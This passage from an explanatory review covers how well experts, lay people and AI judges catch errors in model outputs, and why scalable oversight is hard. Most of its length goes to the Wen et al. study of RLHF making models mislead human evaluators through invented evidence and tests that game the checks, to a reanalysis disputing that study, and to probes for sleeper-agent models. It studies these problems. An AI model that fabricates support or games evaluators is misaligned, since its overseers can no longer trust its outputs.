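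Chi and colleagues conclude that endorsement is especially hard for lay judges to see, but their figures only partly support this. When endorsement was absent, lay majorities correctly said so 86% of the time. Their balanced accuracy for endorsement was 73%, compared with about 73% for soothing and 74% for reframing. Lay majorities could therefore tell whether a behaviour was present about equally well for all three, but they were less inclined to report endorsement. Better instructions might correct some of that. However, individual lay judges agreed with each other much less about endorsement than about the other two behaviours, so caution probably doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

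The agreement figures from the two studies look like this:

| Weighted kappa | Experts with each other | Lay judges with experts | AI judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, median of 21 measures | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Chi and colleagues, soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.67 and 0.72 |
| Chi and colleagues, reframing | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.71 and 0.65 |
| Chi and colleagues, endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

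In the last row, averaged lay ratings of how strongly a reply endorsed the user matched the experts' average about as well as the two experts matched each other. This makes it harder to treat the lay–expert gap as a measure of expertise. The sample is small, and the experts' true agreement could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, but these numbers don't clearly show that expertise affected the ratings.

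The AI judges' figures may also overstate how well they judge compared with people. An average or median of several experts' ratings contains less random error than one expert's rating, so it is easier to agree with. Chi and colleagues point out that an AI judge can therefore agree more closely with the average than two experts agree with each other, without being the better judge. In the empathy study, Gemini's instructions also included three example conversations with the experts' scores. Most of the crowd ratings came from earlier projects, whose workers never saw those scores.

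### When a low score is not a lack of knowledge

Crowd workers can disagree with experts even on judgements that seem to need little special knowledge. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed the ratings that three experts and five crowd workers gave to 1,600 machine-written news summaries. The crowd's agreement with the experts on fluency, meaning whether individual sentences are well formed, was −0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha. Unlike the experts, the crowd workers also barely distinguished between fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source in their ratings.

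Ordinary readers can presumably recognize a well-formed sentence, so they more likely used the scale differently or scored every criterion by their overall impression. Results from AI judges make this more plausible. Two language models also had alphas below zero on fluency, but when Haldar and colleagues trained simple statistical models on the judges' internal activity, these predicted the experts' fluency ratings fairly well, with alphas of up to 0.60. So the judges' internal activity contained the information, but their scores didn't follow the experts' standard. The instructions may also have contributed to the disagreement, because the researchers asked for text without formatting problems and every summary was in lower case.

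A developer would need a different remedy for each explanation. Clearer criteria and worked examples may be enough for judges who misunderstand the scale, but they will not help judges who do not know enough biology to recognize a false claim.

### What experts miss

The comparison also assumes that experts are good at finding errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 university-educated people with teaching experience. They watched 12 teaching videos, scored them on ten aspects, and then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

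They caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers considered valid, and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for two-point changes to 55% for four-point changes. An error counted as caught if they rated their agreement with the AI's score 1 or 2 out of 5, so a looser threshold would have raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

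The 44% figure may be too high for ordinary use, because the researchers excluded planted errors on which expert opinion was unclear or which required knowledge from outside the video. The remaining errors should have been relatively easy to check. The experts also acted on few of their doubts. They revised their own score in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17% of cases where it was correct. The experiment had no lay group, so it can't show how much the experts' teaching experience helped.

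In one natural error, the narrator of a biology video placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis, although it happens before meiosis begins. The AI judge noticed the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. They were experts in teaching, so they could judge the video's pacing but not its facts. Adding more teachers would not have helped, because they all lacked the same knowledge.

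The experts agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's scores and reasons (Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50). Dong and colleagues treat this as a benefit, and the experts' scores also moved somewhat closer to a consensus formed without AI. But people who read the same advice tend to agree more whether or not it is right, so experts' agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct once they have seen an AI's verdict.

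### Where experts are still ahead

The strongest recent evidence that models have not outrun experts comes from business advice. In *EuroExec* (2026), Arnal, Denfir and colleagues had 47 professionals write 413 questions based on real cases, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Two experts graded every answer from six leading models, which took more than 4,000 hours. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the checklist.

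The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions. Experts wrote their own answers to 33 of the questions. Graders who didn't know which answers were human judged that the experts' answers solved the question 92.4% of the time, and ranked them above all six models' answers 74% of the time.

Two design choices make the gap look larger than it probably is. Question writers had to revise each question or checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. This excluded questions that the model handled well. The same people also wrote the human answers, so they knew what the checklists required. The blind rankings are better evidence because they didn't depend on the checklists, although graders may have recognized a human style.

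Newer models have not clearly closed this gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the group's standard for an employee. So in some professional work, people can still recognize better answers than the models produce. Because EuroExec had no lay judges, it doesn't show whether an ordinary manager could tell the difference.

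The business experts often disagreed about individual answers. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two people rank the same items, was only 0.34 for their preferences. Ignoring ties, two experts put a given pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed somewhat more about the checklist, at 0.43. Averaging over many questions removes much of this noise, but it doesn't help a manager decide whether one particular answer is sound. Arnal and colleagues found that 150 questions would have been enough to rank the six models reliably.

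### AI graders and lay graders

The same researchers used another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, to grade all the answers. Its rankings agreed with individual experts' rankings (a tau of 0.47 for preferences) more than the experts' rankings agreed with each other. It also placed the six models in the same overall order as the experts did, but it exaggerated the differences between them. It gave the best model 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave 4.14, and the weakest 2.72 where the experts gave 3.04.

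Arnal and colleagues argue that the higher correlation is an artefact of these more extreme scores, and that human judgment remains unmatched. Their argument is incomplete because tau depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scale doesn't change. However, a judge could get a high tau by consistently favouring the generally stronger models and still miss what was unusual about a particular answer. On this evidence, the AI judge seems good enough to rank models. It seems less suitable for deciding whether an answer passes, because it found that the weakest model met 27% of the checklist items, while the experts found 38%.

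*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts as graders. Both followed the scoring guides that experts had used. Three administrative assistants graded school students' essays, and three research assistants who knew little biology graded a language model's answers to specialist biology questions. The researchers measured how far each grade was from the experts' grade, as a share of the full scale.

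After adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error on essays was 3 points lower than the non-experts', a statistically significant difference. On biology it was 1.5 points lower, which could be chance. Without the adjustment, the biology difference was 5.3 points and statistically significant. With only three people in each group, one careless grader can change the result, so the safest reading is that GPT-4.1 was at least as good as the non-experts. GPT-4.1, now an old model, also cost less than a thousandth as much.

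The non-experts also did rather well, with grades on the biology answers that were off by about 19% of the scale on average. This is perhaps partly because the scoring guide lets people without a biology degree check for the points that a biologist considers important. The guide therefore supplies some of the expertise that the comparison is supposed to measure, but it can do so only where experts already know what a good answer contains.

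### Time, stability and taste

Lay and expert judges often differ in more than expertise. The research assistants in the RAND pilot graded 48 biology answers in about four hours, or five minutes per answer, and the instructions discouraged them from searching the web. The EuroExec experts spent about five hours on the six answers to each question, or 50 minutes per answer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their crowd workers may have put in less effort than the specialists. A fair comparison would give both groups the same time, tools and incentives.

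Lay judges may also have no firm opinion about which output is better. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 crowd workers to choose the better of two AI responses and explain their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the next page secretly showed the response they had rejected and presented it as their choice. Participants failed to report the switch in 91% of 200 such trials, and some explained why the response they had rejected was better. Forgetfulness or trust in the website could account for part of this, and Wu didn't test experts, who might do no better. If lay judges often contradict themselves, they will also often contradict experts, whatever they know. Asking judges to rate some outputs twice would help to separate a lack of expertise from a lack of settled opinion.

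The hardest problem is that experts and lay judges may want different things from an answer. In one part of the empathy study, the people who had asked for support also rated how the responses made them feel. On six measures, the crowd agreed with these ratings more than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 versus 0.11). If the question is whether a response makes someone feel understood, that person's own rating is arguably the ground truth, and by that standard the experts did worse than the crowd. Kumar and colleagues suggest that support-seekers and crowd workers may both give generous ratings out of politeness, which would inflate the agreement between them.

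The same ambiguity affects the finding that lay judges liked the friend's and therapist's replies equally. Agreeing with a user who has been treated unfairly can be good support, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether the replies left anyone better or worse off. Lay judges can be wrong about whether a reply endorses the user's version of events, but whether it should is partly a matter of values, so they aren't necessarily mistaken when they disagree with clinicians about that. Evidence about what later happened to the users would help settle which group's preferences served them better.

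## How error detection changes as the judged model gets stronger

Comparing expert and lay judges on a fixed set of outputs measures the gap at one moment. To see how the gap changes as models improve, researchers keep the evaluator the same and have it judge increasingly strong models. They also need to vary the evaluator, because in practice models and evaluators usually improve together, so a steady share of errors caught could mean that both have changed or that neither has.

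A grid experiment varies both the evaluator and the model being judged. Every model answers the same problems and judges every model's answers, and an answer key shows which answers are correct. Each row of the results shows one evaluator's judgments of increasingly skilled models, and each column shows different evaluators' judgments of one model's answers.

### Fifteen models judging each other

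In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou and colleagues built a grid from GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight test mathematics (2,347 problems), one tests general knowledge (1,196) and three test reasoning in ordinary language (901). Each model answered each problem 64 times.

A model's generating skill is the share of its answers that are right. A problem's difficulty is the share of right answers it gets, averaged over all 15 models, so 0.2 is hard and 0.9 is easy. As evaluators, the models wrote out their reasoning and gave a verdict without seeing the answer key. Zhou and colleagues used three measures of verifying skill: the catch rate, the share of right answers accepted, and the average of the two (balanced accuracy).

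Two precautions make the comparison fairer. Evaluators judged eight answers per problem from each model, half of them wrong where possible, so a strong model's errors were not unusually rare. The catch rates also come only from problems that every model got wrong at least once. Otherwise, the strong models' errors would have come mostly from harder problems, and difficulty alone might have explained a lower catch rate.

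### Stronger models' errors are harder to catch

The fall in catch rate mentioned earlier comes from this grid. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Catch rates also fell for nearly every other evaluator, in all three subject areas. The share of right answers accepted was already above 70% in most pairings and rose slightly as the judged model improved.

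The share of errors that go undetected therefore rises from 32% to 83%. Fewer errors reach users only if the stronger model makes fewer than 39% as many errors as the weaker one.

Zhou and colleagues think that weak models make surface errors that are easy to notice, while strong models make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers picked from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. Because the answer contradicts itself, an evaluator can reject it without solving the problem.

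To test the explanation, they had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These errors were less common in wrong answers from stronger models. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because GPT-4.1-mini may overlook contradictions in a strong model's work. A more direct test would check whether evaluators catch a single model's wrong answers more often when they contain these errors.

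*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that both people and models have more trouble detecting missing premises than contradictions or invented claims. A strong model makes this kind of error when it overlooks one case in a proof, and nothing in the text draws attention to the omission.

The decline also appears with newer models. Zhou and colleagues found it when they used two reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before giving a verdict, as evaluators, and when they used a model with 235 billion parameters. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, on five benchmarks. The most accurate models' explanations tended to be among the least helpful to AI raters that had to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the difference came mainly from the wrong answers.

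In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps to establish the ground truth. When the same three models evaluated the solutions, all of them caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest solver, with only 4 of its 72 solutions fully correct. Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, even though GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions, so the difficulty of catching a model's errors does not depend only on how well it solves problems.

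Pandit and colleagues report two kinds of average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. Together, these averages imply the following rates:

| Evaluator | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker evaluators accepted almost everything, even though 42% of the steps were wrong. A developer who saw only their approval rates would conclude that the proofs were nearly flawless.

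### Why a better evaluator helps little on hard problems

In Zhou and colleagues' grid, models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers too. On problems of medium difficulty, the relationship was nearly linear. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. For example, on problems with difficulty scores between 0.2 and 0.3, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had balanced accuracy of around 70%.

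The likely reason is that evaluators often check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct answer of 1/3 to a probability problem because it had calculated 1/5 itself. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers contained a solving mistake like this. Even the best evaluators failed many of the hard problems, so their own solutions were a poor standard for comparison.

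This also explains how evaluators could do worse than chance on some multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the evaluator always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, and it accepts a wrong answer whenever the judged model chose the same one. If the wrong choices are spread evenly, the evaluator catches half of the errors, which gives a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options, it would catch eight errors in nine and score 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

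Harder problems mainly lowered the share of correct answers that the models accepted. The share of errors caught had no consistent relationship with difficulty for the instruction-tuned models, but the two reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems. Being able to solve a problem was not always enough to judge answers to it accurately. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 10 points.

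On the olympiad proofs, GPT-5 and two open models from OpenAI judged steps more accurately when they reasoned for longer, but pooling up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller open model made almost no difference. Different instructions can also raise the catch rate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small models found most errors in proofs when given a varied set of prompts designed for the purpose, but these prompts also made them reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

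### Where checking is easier than doing

Much of the hope for scalable oversight rests on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes a strong version of this view to Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Computer science has a precise form of the idea in NP, a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, though most researchers believe some are very slow to find. Factoring a large number is a familiar example. *LLM verification* (2025) also lists Sudoku and formal proofs, which are written so that a computer can check every step. A person still has to make sure the formal statement means what they intended.

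*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that these examples are selected, since NP contains the problems that are easy to check and is therefore weak evidence about problems in general. The post's counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

A commenter on the post argues that an evaluator doesn't have to judge every possible program. If a program doesn't obviously stop, the evaluator can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The commenter also argues that it is hard to tell whether software is secure, but usually easy to confirm a security hole once someone has pointed it out. An AI critic could then search for holes and a person could check what it found.

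This answers the counterexample well but leaves two difficulties. A model trying to fool the evaluator will look for flawed work that seems obviously fine, and confirming every flaw a critic reports doesn't show that no others remain. The grid results make the second difficulty more serious, because evaluators missed most of the errors some models made, even though nobody had asked those models to hide them.

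In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues used 37 models and nine benchmarks to measure how the benefit of checking answers varies between tasks. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of the answers an evaluator accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If 75% of all answers are right and 87% of accepted answers are right, the gain is 12 percentage points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for science questions and general knowledge. This makes sense, because a person who doesn't know a fact usually can't tell whether someone else has recalled it correctly.

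Pandit and colleagues argue that checking was also easier than doing on the olympiad problems. When the three models judged their own solutions, they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But the share they had got right is also the deference baseline, so the comparison shows only that the models usually beat that baseline on their own work.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not report

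An evaluator that notices an error is not much use to a person unless it can say what the error is. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied these two abilities separately. They trained OpenAI models of five strengths to write summaries on a given topic, to say whether a summary contained a flaw, and to describe the flaw. Each model learned all three tasks together, so its critiques could in principle draw on all the information it used to reach its yes-or-no verdicts.

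They then compared the model's abilities to generate, judge and critique answers on a common scale. The generator–discriminator gap measures how well a model can tell which of its own answers are poor. The critique–discriminator gap measures how much better its yes-or-no verdicts are than its explanations. In a simplified example, a model might correctly flag 80 out of 100 flawed summaries but describe a real flaw in only 55 of them. For the other 25, it signals a problem but gives a human reader no usable reason.

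Saunders and colleagues found no clear trend of models' critiques catching up with their verdicts as the models became stronger. They suggest that large models may contain relevant knowledge that does not appear in their critiques. Some of the gap may instead exist because a model can predict that a summary is flawed from its style or length without detecting any particular flaw.

The same experiment included a small grid whose results agree with Zhou and colleagues' main finding. Stronger models' summaries were harder to critique, even among those in which people had found a flaw. But when each model critiqued its own summaries, the stronger models did better, because their skill at critiquing improved faster than their errors became harder to find. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. This comparison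 is the closest the experiment comes to testing unaided people against stronger models, but it is hard to interpret because the summaries probably also improved.

Lu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. This may be because these models already check their work as they go, so the errors left in a final answer have already survived one check by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1–2% for two older model families.

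### When the evaluator makes the same mistakes

A second model is most useful as an evaluator when its mistakes differ from those of the model it judges. Researchers measuring how much the mistakes overlap have to correct for chance agreement, as they must with human judges, because two accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, which makes this correction with the same formula as Cohen's kappa. Unlike an earlier measure, CAPA counts two models as agreeing on a wrong answer only if they choose the same one. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one. If two models have accuracies a and b on questions with n options, their chance agreement is:

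a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (n − 1)

Suppose both models are right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same answer on about 81% of questions, and only 0.4% of those shared answers would be wrong. Now suppose each model is still right 90% of the time, but both are right on 85% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 5%. They agree on 90% of questions, and CAPA is 0.46 if they are fully confident in each answer. Although they agree more often, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because 5.6% of their shared answers are now wrong, about 14 times the earlier share.

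Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 other models' answers to 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the judged model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Similarity may therefore account for part of the fall from 68% to 17% in Zhou and colleagues' grid, where the evaluator and the stronger model were both Qwen models. It is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the trend appeared with evaluators from several developers.

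Using a different evaluator from the same developer may not be enough. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this more strictly by having six models judge only wrong answers to medical questions about images, without knowing which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, after adjustment for how lenient each evaluator was and how convincing each model's errors were.

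Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, adding more AI evaluators will help less and less. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. Under a standard formula for equally correlated votes, the effective number of votes is:

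n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When the correlation between judges' errors is about 0.44, nine judges are worth two independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 2.3.

The evidence is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 checked whether work met a list of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and the others too lenient. But even a low overlap can be higher than chance. If two evaluators each made unrelated errors on 15% of items, both would be wrong on only about 8% of the items that at least one got wrong. Without a correction like the one in CAPA, it is hard to say how independent these evaluators were.

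### Measuring the last few errors

The largest grids used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, and repeating them gets harder as models improve. Zhou and colleagues could compare catch rates only on problems that all 15 models sometimes got wrong. With stronger models, fewer such problems remain, and they are less typical of ordinary work. The estimates also become noisy. A model that is right 99% of the time makes about 10 errors in 1,000 answers. If an evaluator catches five, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%.

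Mistakes in the answer key matter more too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that human annotators had marked as correct but AI evaluators had rejected. When the evaluator was GPT-5-mini or a stronger model, most of these proofs contained a critical error that the annotators had missed. The experiment had counted those rejections as evaluator errors.

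The opposite mistake, in which the key marks a right answer as wrong, makes evaluators' catch rates look too low. Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 1,000 questions. If a model is right 75% of the time, only about 3% of its answers marked wrong are actually right, compared with about a third if it is right 98% of the time. An evaluator that correctly accepts these right answers will seem to miss errors. Strong models that agree on them will also seem to share mistakes, which could account for some of the rise in similarity that Goel and colleagues found.

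## An experiment on whether human feedback trains models to mislead, and the dispute over it

In the grid experiments, errors became harder to catch as models became more skilled. Training on human approval might make errors harder to catch without adding any skill, because a model can earn approval by just sounding right. Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for a model becoming more convincing when it is wrong, without its developers aiming for that. Other researchers often cite the group's experiment, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, as evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. A later reanalysis found problems in the training code that cast doubt on that interpretation.

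### Three rewards and a hypothesis

The experiment compares three rewards: true correctness (from an answer key or a full set of unit tests), the judgment of one person with limited time, and the automatic proxy for such judgments used during RLHF.

RLHF raises the proxy score. If the proxy rewards something other than correctness, such as confident wording, the model can gain reward without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Because the proxy imitates human verdicts, people may share its weaknesses. Wen and colleagues therefore predicted that approval would rise more than correctness and that evaluators would accept a larger share of wrong outputs.

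A model that learns to trick the proxy may not be able to trick people, because the proxy scores its outputs throughout training and the people who judge the finished model do not. Many tricks that work on a proxy look absurd to a person. An earlier summarization model, for example, scored well on an automatic measure of summary quality by writing barely readable summaries. A developer who reads a few of those will see the problem, but might never notice a trick that also works on people.

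### Tasks, models and proxies

For question answering, Wen and colleagues used the QuALITY stories, with two options per question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of problems averaging 34 unit tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Llama 2 answered the questions and DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs. The researchers trained each model to imitate good examples, then compared it before and after RLHF.

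The experiment used two reward models for question answering. The task-specific one learned from human judgments of answers and arguments from an earlier experiment on AI debate. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to the same prompt.

No comparable set of human verdicts existed for programs. In a pilot study, people checked programs mostly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest APPS tests for each problem, meaning those that the untrained model's programs passed most often. This proxy's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness. The proxy therefore imitated these evaluators fairly well, but the programming model never trained on human feedback.

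### The evaluators

The question-answering evaluators were 35 freelancers, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to judge an answer and could consult the story. The programming evaluators were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. No evaluator in either group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

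Wen and colleagues hired 45 freelancers and 20 students and screened them in a training phase. They removed freelancers with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model said, and students who cheated or wrote careless tests. The remaining evaluators were probably harder to fool than typical crowd workers. They also earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to try.

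Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so an answer of 50% counted as rejection.

### Results

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose and verdicts became less accurate:

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
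| Rise in approval rate | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first column, approval rose by only 6 points while the false positive rate rose by 24. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, evaluators must also have accepted correct answers roughly 10 points less often. Their verdicts ended up less accurate than random guessing. By the same calculation, acceptance of correct answers hardly changed with the general reward model.

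The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Each set-up has at most about 100 such questions, so each rise has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. All three rises exceed that, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the freelancers in the two question-answering set-ups and for nine of the ten students, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results either. Evaluators also tried at least as hard with the trained model. Freelancers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

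Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions or problems. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the proxies. This suggests that flaws in the proxies, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect. It doesn't show whether a real developer's reward model would have the same flaws.

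### How the outputs misled people

In question answering, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly afterwards. Before RLHF, the invented quotations were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After RLHF, the model supported one wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked them against the story.

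The arguments also became more consistent. Before RLHF, the model might begin by defending one option and finish by defending the other, so a reader could tell something was wrong without opening the story. After RLHF, its arguments more often stuck to one option, and their reasoning errors were subtler. Contradictions also became rarer in the wrong answers of stronger models in the grid experiments, but the RLHF-trained model learned to avoid them without becoming more accurate.

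Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on reading the code. They contained fewer of the errors that student evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

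Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit people's tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and people also write simple tests. Some of the trained model's programs were more misleading than the untrained model's but also better. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the untrained model's passed none. In another, the trained model's program passed 26.8% and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests. The experiment counted a program as correct only if it passed every test, so its measure of correctness missed partial improvement.

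### A detector that did not transfer

If training can make errors convincing to people, developers might instead look for signs of deception inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Researchers at Anthropic had built one that detected flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appears in its instructions. They built the probe from a single pair of examples in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, answering yes in one and no in the other. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two examples gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity during any other output lies along that direction.

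This method scored an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the internal activity and testing many settings, but even the best version did little better than chance at detecting their own model's wrong programs.

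They conclude that success at detecting deliberately planted deception is a poor guide to success at detecting the unintended kind. That seems right, but the probe's failure doesn't show that the trained model was hiding anything. A sleeper agent has two modes of behaviour, so its internal activity has to differ between them. A small model that writes a wrong program may contain no information that the program is wrong, in which case a probe has nothing to detect.

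### What the reanalysis found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They ran the original question-answering code with the general reward model and got the original pattern, with reward rising during training and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues released chose B for 88.5% of questions.

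A model that always gives the same letter, regardless of the story, is right about half the time on questions with two options. Once it answers this way, it can raise its reward only through its argument. Chandna and colleagues searched the code for the cause and found that neither the model nor the reward model had enough information for its task.

In both question-answering set-ups, the reward model scored answers and their arguments during RLHF without the story. It received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could not check quotations or claims about the plot. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories, so it could learn what a convincing argument sounds like but had little basis for learning which answers were right.

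The model being trained received only the beginning of each story. The code limited its input to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the stories average about 5,000. Llama 2 could accept 4,096 tokens, so that model's limit explains only part of the cut. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened texts and asked whether the shortened text was still enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of training questions and 86.4% of validation questions.

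This matters a great deal for the finding that correctness barely improved. If a model can work out the answer to 11.4% of the questions and has to guess on the rest, its accuracy can't exceed about 56%. The model started at about 52%, so even perfect training could have added only about four points. The ceiling may be somewhat higher, because the wording of a question or its options can hint at the answer. Wen and colleagues also saw some improvement when they rewarded true correctness. Even so, the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether RLHF makes a model more accurate.

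The programming code had a milder version of the same problem. It cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which affected about 30% or 35% of them (the post gives both figures). It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, although some reference solutions are longer. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limits may have pushed the model towards dense programs, or towards complicated ones that cover cases missing from the description, either of which would be harder for people to read. They did not test this by retraining the model.

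| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator in training lacks the story | While learning to judge and during RLHF | During RLHF | Does not apply |
| Model receives a shortened text | Yes, usually too short to settle the answer | Yes, usually too short to settle the answer | Yes, for about a third of problems |
| Output limit suspected of affecting style | No | No | Yes |
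| Reanalysis retrained the model with fixes | No | Yes | No |

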